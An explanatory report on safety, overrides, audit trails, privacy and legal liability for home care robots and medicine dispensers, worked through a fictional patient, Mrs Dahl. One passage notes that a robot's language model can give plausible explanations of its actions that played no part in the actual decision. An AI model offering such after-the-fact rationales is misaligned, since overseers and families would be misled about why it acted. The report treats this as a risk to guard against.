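The software should reject any change based on an out-of-date plan and show the person making it what has changed. For example, a nurse might open Mrs Dahl's plan at 07:30 and save a new reminder time at 07:45, after the doctor has stopped a blood thinner at 07:40. Giving priority to the latest command would be simpler, but if the software saved the nurse's whole copy, the blood thinner would go back on the list. Each plan also needs a version number, so that a dispenser coming back online doesn't replace a new plan with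 an older one that arrives late.

### Operators who steer from elsewhere

1X's humanoid NEO is the best-known test of remote operation in homes. The company has not specified which functions will work without human help in the first robots it delivers, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. A family buying one for a relative therefore can't know how often a remote operator would need to see into the home.

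Delay limits what an operator can safely do. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach her, she needs 0.6 seconds to react, and her command takes another 0.2 seconds to get back, the robot keeps moving for a second before it begins to brake. A hand moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time, which is too far when it is holding a cup near Mrs Dahl's face. To stop within 10 centimetres, it would have to move at less than 10 centimetres per second. The robot should therefore measure the delay continuously and slow down as it grows. *Physical AI* recommends giving the robot a safe way to wait when the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin.

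The connection may also fail completely. The Siemens robot stands still when it loses contact with its controller. In Mrs Dahl's home, the robot would have to go into the safe state for whatever it was doing and tell her that nobody is steering it. It should also discard any waiting commands. Otherwise, if the link returns after 40 seconds and the robot completes a movement the operator began before the break, its hand may go to where Mrs Dahl was sitting before she leaned forward. The operator needs to look at the room again before moving the robot.

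Public descriptions of NEO cover headsets and privacy in much more detail than operator training. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that operators wear virtual-reality headsets and work from a list of tasks that the owner can adjust. The robot isn't meant to pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. An operator who is good at folding towels may still not know what to do if a resident slides off a chair.

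Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which frontline staff in hospitals and care homes asked for training and clear escalation procedures before using video robots routinely in dementia care. An operator controlling a robot in a patient's home needs at least as much. She should practise with delays and dropped connections, learn when not to let go of a patient, and know whom to call in an emergency. She should not lift Mrs Dahl unless she has the training a carer would need to do it in person.

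Consent involves more people than the robot's owner. If Mrs Dahl's daughter bought the robot, she may schedule the sessions, but the operator will see Mrs Dahl and perhaps a visiting nurse or friend. Mrs Dahl should be able to refuse each session when it starts, and a light or a spoken announcement should make it obvious that a person is watching. In an opinion piece on using such robots in homes and eldercare, The Robot Report also argues that 1X would need to be open about when somebody is controlling the robot remotely.

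1X also promises that owners can set areas that operators must not enter, according to Particle's *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. Mrs Dahl would probably choose the bathroom, but she may also be most likely to need help there. She could decide in advance that an operator may enter if she calls for help or doesn't answer, and that a nurse should then see the picture without the usual blurring. 1X's chief executive told an interviewer that the robot works better the more data its owner gives up. That trade may be acceptable for laundry, but a patient who needs help to eat or wash is much less free to refuse it, so her care should not depend on agreeing to extra recording for the company's benefit.

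### Rehearsing an override

Mrs Dahl should practise each override at home when the robot arrives, after any change to its controls and perhaps every three months. She should practise in realistic conditions, trying the spoken stop with the television on and the wearable button while sitting on the floor, if she can get down and up safely with help. To rehearse the power cut, a nurse unplugs the dispenser and asks whoever is supposed to have the key to open it and find the right sachet. To rehearse the 07:40 case, staff disconnect the dispenser, load a sachet of sweets and send a change 20 minutes before the sachet is due.

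Failed lifts should be practised with a weighted dummy, never a patient. The manufacturer can cut the robot's power and connection at different points in the movement. The service should then repeat the test in a furnished room, because a chair or rug may prevent the robot from lowering its load as planned.

The service should set a time limit before each rehearsal and count the override as failed if any of these things happens:

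- The person can't find, reach or use the control.
- The robot doesn't reach its safe state in time.
- The robot stops, but the stop leaves the patient in danger or without a medicine she needs.
- The screen shows success before the robot has carried out the command.
- The robot starts again without permission.
- It works only because somebody outside the plan happens to be there, such as a visiting daughter.

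A rehearsal also fails if Mrs Dahl wants the robot to stop but doesn't press the button because she is afraid of breaking it. Staff should record how long it takes to stop the robot and how long it takes to restore her care. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring the time to recover from faults, among other measures. If the dispenser locks within two seconds but nobody brings the other two tablets until evening, the override as a whole has failed even though the hold worked.

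One patient's rehearsals are too few to show that failures are rare. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. A service with 300 patients who each rehearse four times a year would have 1,200 results, and if none of them failed, that upper limit would fall to 0.25 per cent. But a low average failure rate can include a patient who fails every time. If Mrs Dahl can't make herself understood over the television, the service should give her a different control, and the robot shouldn't approach her unattended until she has managed to stop it.

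## What the audit trail should contain and who may read it

A month after an override, the people involved may not remember who stopped the dispenser or why. If Mrs Dahl then has a stroke, her doctor will want to know whether she had missed any doses of her blood thinner. But an audit trail detailed enough to show this would also show when she gets up, when she goes away and which illnesses she has.

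### Five facts about one dose

The dispense record is the part of the trail that covers medicines. It should store five facts about each dose separately.

| Fact | Where the evidence comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Due | The care plan in force at that time | Whether the plan was right |
| Released | A sensor in the dispenser | Whether Mrs Dahl noticed |
| Removed | A sensor at the outlet | Who took the sachet, and what happened to the tablets |
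| Reported as taken | Mrs Dahl's answer on the screen or by phone | Whether she remembers correctly |
| Seen to be taken | A named person who watched, in the room or by video | Very little, unless she hid a tablet in her cheek |

Dispensers are good at measuring whether patients remove their sachets. Socialstyrelsen's *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, includes statistics from three municipalities in which patients removed the sachet on time in more than 99 per cent of cases. The board points out that this doesn't show whether they took the tablets. Mrs Dahl might put the sachet in her cardigan pocket when the phone rings and forget about it. She is due 730 doses a year, so if she removed 99 per cent of the sachets on time but forgot to take the tablets from 3 per cent of those, about 7 missed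 doses would set off an alarm and about 22 would not.

The evidence also gets weaker once a patient has settled in. In the three municipalities, staff visit at dose times for about two weeks and watch the patient use the machine and take her tablets. After that, she manages alone, and her record should change from "seen to be taken" to "removed". Otherwise, a nurse reading it in the third month might think somebody was still watching.

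The audit trail should also record a separate time for each fact. The Swedish dispensers have a travel mode that releases sachets in advance. If Mrs Dahl leaves on Friday afternoon to stay with a friend, she may remove Saturday evening's sachet more than 24 hours before the dose is due. The dispenser can record when she removes the sachet, but only Mrs Dahl or her friend can report whether she took the tablets.

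The central system should create an entry for each due dose, because a dispenser that has stopped working can't record that it released nothing. A nurse told Socialstyrelsen about a dispenser that stopped working without raising an alarm, which left a patient without important medicines for three days. A central system that holds the care plan can check each due dose against the dispenser's releases and alert somebody if one is missing.

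Existing standards for medicine records don't suit dispensers well. *CP.6.1 Manage Medication Administration*, a draft specification from the health data standards organisation HL7, lists what software should be able to store, including the medicine's lot number and expiry date, the dose, the professional who gave it and the reason if nobody did. The software must also handle information about a second professional who witnessed the dose. HL7 wrote the specification for places where a professional gives the medicine, although it recommends a tag for medicines that patients take by themselves.

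One optional feature fills in the record automatically once the software has verified the professional, patient, medicine, dose, route and time. If a home care service adapted this feature carelessly, the record would show that Mrs Dahl had received a dose when the machine had only released it. Any fact that nobody has checked should appear as "unknown".

### A missed 08:00 dose, entry by entry

The sample trail below covers a morning when Mrs Dahl oversleeps. All names, numbers and times are fictional.

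| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 07:55 | Dispenser 20417 | Software 5.2.1; own clock, checked against the central server at 03:00 and 0.4 seconds slow |
| 07:55 | Dispenser | Care plan version 14, by Dr Berg, 2 March, 16:10; dose window 08:00 to 09:00 |
| 07:56 | Dispenser | Next sachet has package code D-0800-311, which matches the plan |
| 08:00 | Central system | Dose due |
| 08:00 | Dispenser | First reminder, with voice, light and text; no button press |
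| 08:15, 08:30, 08:45 | Dispenser | Three more reminders; no button press |
| 09:00 | Dispenser | Sachet moved to the locked container; reason: window ended without a button press |
| 09:00 | Central system | Alarm sent to practical nurse Sami Aho; reached his phone at 09:00; no reply |
| 09:10 | Central system | Alarm sent to registered nurse Anna Lind; she replied at 09:14 |
| 09:16 | Anna Lind | Phoned Mrs Dahl, who had overslept and reported no tablets taken, no fall and no bleeding |
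| 09:25 | Anna Lind | Override: give the dose late; reason: Dr Berg agreed by phone, next dose stays at 20:00 |
| 10:02 | Sami Aho | Opened the container with key 7 and took out sachet D-0800-311 |
| 10:05 | Sami Aho | Saw Mrs Dahl swallow all three tablets |
| 10:08 | Anna Lind | Closed the alarm; outcome: dose taken about two hours late |

From this trail, an investigator can work out that the service took 14 minutes to reply and 65 minutes to get the tablets to Mrs Dahl. The alarm reached Aho's phone, so a lost signal doesn't explain the first ten minutes. He may have been driving or washing another patient, or he may have thought the alarm was somebody else's job. One municipality told Socialstyrelsen that staff had been unsure who should handle a dispenser's alarm, and this had led to incidents.

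The package code should link to the pharmacy's list of the three tablets. Otherwise, nobody could tell from the trail whether Mrs Dahl had missed her blood thinner or only a vitamin pill. The trail should also include the dose window, because staff can change it. Bodens kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden, tells patients that the time window for reminders is adjustable. If somebody had changed Mrs Dahl's window the week before to end at noon, the alarm for the same missed dose would have gone off three hours later than it did, and an investigator would need to know who had made the change.

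The care plan version shows which instructions the dispenser was following and who wrote them. It should also show who is responsible for the steps the service hasn't taken over. Ulricehamns kommun (2023), another Swedish municipality, requires the patient's record to state which medicine tasks its staff have taken over and which the patient or a relative still does, such as renewing prescriptions or collecting medicines from the pharmacy. If the roll runs out because Mrs Dahl's daughter thought the nurse was renewing the prescription, an investigator will find nothing wrong in the dispenser's entries.

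The record of Lind's override includes her name and reason, but it contains only her account of Dr Berg's agreement. Dr Berg should confirm in the system later that day that he agreed. If he remembers the call differently, he should add his own entry and leave hers unchanged.

### What to add when the robot draws a conclusion

The dispenser locked the sachet away because a window had ended, and anyone can check that with a clock. A robot that infers something from sounds or images needs a fuller entry. Suppose Mrs Dahl's companion robot hears a thud at 21:12 and does nothing. It should record:

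- the input it relied on: ten seconds of sound from the living room, with no usable picture because the light was off;
- the model version: fall detector 3.4, installed on 2 February;
- the confidence: a 34 per cent chance of a fall, when calling somebody requires 50 per cent;
- the alternative it rejected: asking Mrs Dahl whether she was all right, which requires 40 per cent.

An engineer who has the recorded sound and the exact model version can rerun the detector to check whether it produces the same figure. She can also run a newer version on the same sound to check whether the fault remains. She could not do either test if the robot had kept only the words "thud, probably an object".

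A record of the rejected alternative can reveal a bad design even when the software worked as intended. If the detector is well calibrated, about 34 of every 100 thuds with this score are real falls. Asking "Are you all right?" is almost no trouble, so a robot that stays silent at 34 per cent has its threshold set far too high. The manufacturer can check the calibration only by collecting many such entries and finding out what happened each time.

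Recording every estimate this fully isn't practical, because a detector that made one each second would produce 86,400 a day. The robot could instead store the full entry whenever the estimate passed 10 per cent, plus a small random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the worst misses are events to which the detector gave a probability near zero.

Some newer robots can also explain their actions in ordinary sentences. These explanations may help Mrs Dahl's daughter, but a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The audit trail should label each explanation as written after the decision and keep the four items above as evidence.

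### Making later changes visible

If Mrs Dahl came to harm, the service might be tempted to shorten the 14 minutes that Lind's reply took. Hash chaining makes this kind of edit visible. A hash function turns any record into a number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the record gives a completely different number. In a chain, each entry stores a hash calculated from the previous entry's hash and the new record:

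new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

In a toy version, each new hash is found by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the time in the new record and keeping the last three digits. The starting hash is zero, so the record of the locked sachet at 09:00 gives 900. Lind's reply at 09:14 gives 7 × 900 + 914 = 7,214, so the hash is 214. Her override at 09:25 gives 7 × 214 + 925 = 2,423, so the hash is 423.

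Now suppose somebody changes the time of her reply to 09:04. The second hash becomes 204 and the third becomes 353, but the log still has 423 next to the override. Anyone who repeats the sums will find the mismatch. The toy rule has only 1,000 possible results, so different logs will sometimes produce the same one. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share a hash.

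A forger who controls the whole log can still change one entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the system should regularly send its latest hash to somebody outside the service, such as the public care authority. The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about Mrs Dahl. If the authority gets one every midnight, a forger can rewrite only the current day's entries without anyone noticing. The outside copy also shows when somebody has deleted the log's last entries, which the log alone can't reveal because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The draft standard for the ethical black box has only a checksum for each record, which a forger can recalculate.

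Chaining protects a record from later changes, but it doesn't make the record true. If dust covers the outlet sensor and the dispenser records that Mrs Dahl removed a sachet, the chain preserves the error. If Aho, still in his car at 10:05, enters that he saw her swallow the tablets, the chain preserves that false entry too. The dispenser that failed for three days could have had an intact chain with no entries in it.

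Only a second source can expose such errors. Some Swedish home care staff open patients' front doors with a phone app, so a record of the door being unlocked at 09:58 would support Aho's account, and the absence of one would cast doubt on it. When Lind types the wrong time by mistake, she should add a correction that refers to the first entry, so that a reader can see both.

### What European law requires, and from when

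Two European Union (EU) laws will require some home care robots to keep logs, but neither requires a trail like the one above. The first to apply is the Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers must comply with after 20 January 2027, according to Onix, a software vendor. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes logging duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed those duties.

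| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | For how long | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers | A log of interventions and of safety software versions | Five years after each upload | January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself | Manufacturers | Data on the decisions of safety software | One year after collection | January 2027 |
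| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers, who are usually the manufacturers | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, such as a home care service | The same logs, if they control them | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The earlier AI Act date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

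Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* reproduces the first part of the AI Act's logging rule, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The manufacturer must work out which events help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. *Article 12* also lists specific items to record, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, but this list is for remote biometric identification systems and does not mention sachets, thresholds or rejected alternatives.

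The six-month minimum comes from Article 19 for providers, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and from Article 26 for deployers, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. *Article 26* also limits the deployer's duty to logs under its control. If a dispenser sends its logs only to the manufacturer's server, the home care service may have nothing to keep. The purchase contract should therefore guarantee the service its own copy.

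Many home care robots will fall outside these rules. A dispenser that only follows a written schedule is probably not an AI system under the Act. For AI built into a product, whether the rules apply depends largely on whether it serves a safety function, which the Omnibus ties to the purpose the provider gives it. A fall detector sold to protect people's health would qualify. The same software might not qualify if the company sold it as a convenience feature that tells relatives when somebody is up and about.

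The Omnibus also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and the provider's duty in Article 19 to keep logs. They don't have to reflect Article 26, so a home care service that used a mobile robot with an arm, regulated as machinery, could end up with no equivalent duty to keep its logs.

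A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A municipality could therefore buy an AI-equipped dispenser in 2029 that the law does not yet require to keep a log.

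Manufacturers must keep the machinery records "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. So Mrs Dahl's daughter can't use this rule to get the data after a fall. Mrs Dahl would have to ask for her own personal data under data protection law, which may not cover the technical parts of the records.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

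HIPAA is the main US federal law on the privacy of health information. Its Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them to have audit controls, meaning hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. The rule doesn't list which events to record.

If a home care agency covered by HIPAA gave Mrs Dahl her dispenser and the manufacturer stored her data for the agency, both would need these controls. If her daughter bought the same machine online, HIPAA usually wouldn't apply to the manufacturer, because it wouldn't be working for a provider or an insurer. Consumer law and some state privacy laws might still protect her data, and a federal rule can require the company to tell customers about a breach. But she might have no way to learn which employees had looked at her dose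 records. Whoever bought the machine, the delivery log that the FDA recommends for remotely scheduled dispensers would help track the doses.

In England, the main guidance on medicines in home care is a 2017 guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on adults receiving social care in the community. NICE recommends that care workers record the support they give for each medicine on every occasion, including reminding a person to take it or giving it to her, and whether she took or declined it. The service should also agree with the family how to record a dose that a relative gives, for example on a day out.

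NICE's distinctions between reminding, giving and taking fit the five facts well, but its guideline relies on a care worker being present, and nobody is when a dispenser releases a sachet at 08:00. A service could record "released by dispenser, nobody watched" and link the package code to each medicine in the sachet. An empty slot later that morning is not enough reason for a care worker to sign for the dose.

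### What Swedish medicine cabinets record

Some Swedish services already keep a simple access record for medicines. *It is a matter of convenience* (Frennert, Skagert and Williamsson, 2024) draws on 181 photographs that eldercare staff in four municipalities took of the technology they used, along with their comments. Some showed locked medicine cabinets that staff open with a phone app, which records who opened the cabinet and when. Staff felt this made medicines safer. One wrote that loose tablets can be very dangerous for people with dementia, who may not remember whether they have taken them.

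The study collected opinions and did not measure errors or thefts. Alfa eCare, which makes such systems, claims that logging every event minimises waste and theft, but its app listing gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since people have a reason not to steal painkillers if they know their names will appear next to the missing box.

A cabinet log has the same weakness as a record of removed sachets. It shows that somebody used Aho's phone to open the cabinet at 10:02, but not which box they took out or whether Mrs Dahl got the tablets. That person may not have been Aho. *Rutin för hantering av läkemedelsskåp* (Rothman, 2020) sets out the routine for 39 cabinets at Birkagården, a Swedish care residence, where staff with delegated responsibility for medicines can carry a digital key on a card or tag. If a colleague borrows the card or tag, the log records the wrong name.

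At Birkagården, an administrator adds users and decides what they may open. The log should therefore record changes to permissions as well as what users open. Otherwise, an administrator could give a friend access on Friday and remove it on Monday, and the list of current users would then show no trace of it. The administrator also shouldn't be able to edit the log.

More recording can mean more paperwork. Some staff in the study by Frennert and colleagues had to enter the same information on a phone in the patient's home and again on an office computer. Others wrote notes on paper first and typed them up later. An entry that Aho types at 15:00 about a dose at 10:05 is less reliable than one he makes right away, so the trail should show both the time of the event and the time of the entry.

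Aho also has an interest in who reads the log, because it contains his reply times and a manager could use them to rank staff. If he expects that, he may tap "reply" as soon as an alarm arrives and only then finish washing his patient, which would make the reply times useless. The service should tell staff beforehand which uses of the log it allows, and judge a slow reply by what else the person was doing.

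### Giving each reader only what they need

Alfa eCare's app controls access by role, and an audit trail can do the same. The table suggests what each person could see in Mrs Dahl's case.

| Reader | Ordinary access | Access only with a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Dahl | Everything about her, and who else has read it | None needed |
| Daughter | Only what Mrs Dahl has agreed to | Nothing further |
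| Practical nurse | Today's doses, open alarms and notes from recent visits | Older doses |
| Registered nurse and doctor | The full dispense record, overrides and sensor readings | Sound or images from an incident |
| Pharmacist | Care plan versions, package codes and missed doses | Notes from calls about medicines |
| Manufacturer's support desk | Faults, software versions and connection, under a device number | Details of one dose, without her name |
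| Investigator | Nothing | Everything from the period under investigation |

In an emergency, a nurse may need to read more of the record than her role allows. The system should let her open it at once, prompt her for a reason afterwards and notify a second person to check that reason. If Mrs Dahl is bleeding, treating her quickly matters far more than protecting her privacy, so the nurse should not have to wait for permission.

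Mrs Dahl should be able to consent separately to each kind of information her daughter receives. She may want her daughter to hear about an unanswered alarm but not to see that she gets up at eleven most days. The service could ask her about missed-dose alerts, the dose history, sensor readings and pictures one at a time. It should ask again every six months or so, because people forget what they have switched on. She should be able to withdraw any permission without losing the dispenser.

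Even a plain list of doses reveals a lot about Mrs Dahl. The tablet names reveal her illnesses, the button presses show roughly when she gets up, and travel mode shows when the house is empty. A relative who wants her to move into a care home could also print out three months of late doses to argue for the move. She should see what such a list looks like before she agrees to share it.

Visitors also have a claim to privacy. If the robot keeps sound from the living room, it will record the friend who comes on Thursdays and the nurse who phones about another patient. Neither has agreed to be recorded, and Mrs Dahl can't consent for them. A button that stops recording during a visit would help, as long as the trail shows that somebody pressed it and when recording resumed.

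### Summaries, raw recordings and deletion

For most purposes, a short statement can replace a recording. The Swedish municipalities also use cameras for night checks, and staff told Socialstyrelsen that they can see whether a person is in bed but not how she is feeling. One line is enough to record such a check, for example "02:00, in bed, checked by the night team". Storing the picture would add little and leave an image of a sleeping person on a server.

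Summaries are unreliable when the software that writes them has made the mistake. If the fall detector misses Mrs Dahl's fall, it may also summarise the evening as quiet. The robot should therefore keep the original sound or images for a while in an encrypted store. Nobody should be able to open the store unless Mrs Dahl agrees or a serious incident has occurred, and two authorised people must be present when it is opened.

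How long to keep recordings depends on how soon somebody is likely to discover a problem. Suppose Mrs Dahl has one visit a week, falls at a random moment, and nobody learns of it until the next visit. If the robot deletes its recordings after three days, the recording of the fall will be gone in four cases out of seven. Keeping recordings for eight days would cover every case and leave the visitor a day to press "save". With fortnightly visits, the robot would have to keep them for about 15 days, so fewer visits would mean storing more recordings of her home.

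Other parts of the trail need different retention periods. The input behind an inferred decision might be worth keeping for a year if the robot acted on it, since the manufacturer may find a fault months later. The dispense record is part of Mrs Dahl's care record, which national law usually requires the service to keep for years. She usually can't have the record of a missed dose erased for that reason, though she can ask for a video clip to be removed.

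Removing an entry from a hash chain would break the chain, so the system can store each recording separately and put only its hash in the chain. The recording can then be deleted while its hash stays, and the chain still works. If the deleted item was a short fact such as "fell: yes", somebody could recover it by hashing both possible answers and comparing the results with the stored hash. The system should therefore mix a random number into each hash and delete that number together with the fact.

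The trail should also contain an entry for each deletion, with the time, the rule that required it and the person or program that carried it out. If Mrs Dahl's daughter reports a suspected fall, the service should first suspend deletion of that week's records, because an automatic rule could otherwise destroy the evidence overnight.

A dispenser usually goes to another patient when the first no longer needs it. Before then, the service should copy any records it has to keep, wipe the machine's memory and check that the daughter's phone no longer receives alerts from it. If she stayed on the contact list, she would get alerts about a stranger's missed doses, and the stranger's own family might get none.

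## Who is responsible when a checked decision causes harm

An audit trail can show that a nurse closed an alarm at 21:40, but not whether she, her employer or the manufacturer should be held responsible for any harm that followed. Supporters of prior approval want a named professional to be responsible. Critics suspect that this benefits the manufacturer more than the patient.

### How the nearest person takes the blame

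A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of a complex automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing blame, even if she had little control over the system.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The control room didn't show them the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put off dealing with a clogged pipe for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, a problem Airbus already knew about and had begun to fix on other planes.

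Certification rules can add to the imbalance. Elish describes American rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A robot manufacturer could try something similar by writing "a nurse must verify every alert" into the instructions. The robot would then count as working correctly once it sent the alert, even if the nurse had 59 alerts to clear in two hours.

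Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault, and that the technicians couldn't have seen the malfunction. A home care nurse is more exposed to blame, because the audit trail shows that the alarm reached her.

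Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. Some of the operators did make serious mistakes. She writes about public perception, not legal liability, but she warns that perceptions can influence official findings and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### Whether a named checker makes a bad system acceptable

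Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably, which fits the trials of clinicians who accepted wrong advice. He concludes that such rules give a false sense of security, making flawed systems look safe enough to buy, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to frontline staff.

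Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and show that the planned human checks work. The public would then review and approve the explanation. If the algorithm was too unreliable, the agency couldn't justify using it by adding a person to check its decisions.

A public home care service could meet the first half of Green's proposal quite easily, by testing whether its nurses catch planted errors before it buys a fall detector. Public approval of every dispenser model seems excessive, since Green's main examples are courts, police and welfare agencies, where an algorithm can help to put someone in jail.

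Supporters of naming a checker reply that otherwise nobody is held responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this the problem of many hands. So many programmers and executives worked on the Therac-25 that it was hard to say which of them was responsible. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society. In Mrs Dahl's case, if no particular nurse had to close the alarm, each of three nurses on duty could assume that another had phoned her.

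The record of a checked decision should name the nurse who checked it and give her reason. The service and the manufacturer should record the same details for the manager who decided how many alarms she would get in a shift and the engineer who approved the threshold that triggers them. Both had more time to think than she did. People can be required to explain a decision without having to pay for the harm.

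### What EU law requires of checkers and their employers

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between two parties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, according to the text reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal. The second column gives examples of what each could mean for a nurse who receives alarms from Mrs Dahl's fall detector.

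| What the overseer must be able to do | What the nurse might need |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions | A notice that the detector can't see the bathroom, and the time of its last reading |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training with wrong alerts and with missed falls |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what "62 per cent" means |
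| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that sends help even if the detector reports no fall |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop that leaves the robot able to call for help |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act imposes these duties in addition to others on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for an inaccurate detector by telling a nurse to watch it.

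The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak, though. The manufacturer must enable the nurse to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the robot, but awareness did little to protect the trained doctors in the ChatGPT trials. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers (here, the manufacturer) and deployers (the home care service). The home care service decides how many alarms the nurse has to read on the screen the manufacturer designs.

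Article 26 covers the service, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's text, the service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and immediately tell the manufacturer about any serious incident. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities. The article sets no maximum number of patients per nurse and lets the service organise its own staff, but a nurse with two minutes per alarm could reasonably argue that she lacked the necessary support.

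### When a home care robot counts as high-risk

AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must check before sale (a third-party conformity assessment). Medical device law is one of those laws, so a fall detector sold to monitor patients could qualify.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed them to exclude AI that only adds convenience. AI whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by calling a fall detector a convenience feature. The manufacturer could argue that a failed detector leaves Mrs Dahl no worse off than having none, but that argument would be much weaker if the service had cut her visits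 because she had one.

| Robot | Article 14 (design for oversight) | Article 26 (competent staff) | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion robot that infers emotions from a patient's face or voice | Applies | Applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Fall detector in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Applies, but the Commission may limit it | Applies | 2 August 2028 |
| Mobile robot with an arm, regulated as machinery | Reaches the manufacturer through new machinery rules | Does not apply | By 2 August 2028 |
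| Dispenser that only follows a schedule | Probably not AI under the Act | Probably not AI under the Act | None |

The earlier date applies to the companion robot because the Act itself lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. For medical devices, the Commission can limit Article 14 where device law already gives equal protection, but this power doesn't extend to Article 26.

Machinery is an exception because few of the AI Act's articles still apply to it directly, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the planned machinery rules, a robot that lifts a client would need controls that let a person oversee it. The AI Act wouldn't require the home care service to assign someone competent to use those controls, but national care law might.

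### Decisions with no person in them

Green notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data. Someone who has consented can still ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

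Releasing Mrs Dahl's 08:00 sachet is probably outside Article 22 because her doctor has already made the decision. Withholding her blood thinner because of an oxygen reading could well fall within it if nobody reviewed the reading. If a nurse pressed "agree" after three seconds, the decision would still be effectively automated, and European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token human involvement isn't enough. A service that added the nurse only to get around Article 22 would be using oversight in the way Green objects to.

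### Claiming for a defective robot

None of these duties requires anyone to pay for Mrs Dahl's care after an injury. The EU's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

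Software counts as a product, so fall-detection software can be defective even if the robot's motors and sensors work perfectly. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, how people can be expected to use the product and the needs of its intended users. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it.

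Once Mrs Dahl has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require that evidence to be easy to understand, which would help with a log full of private codes. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* describes a German draft under which courts could also order a manufacturer to compile documents that don't exist yet.

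The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence it has.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm.
- The technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

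If she has established the defect and her injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can try to disprove each presumption.

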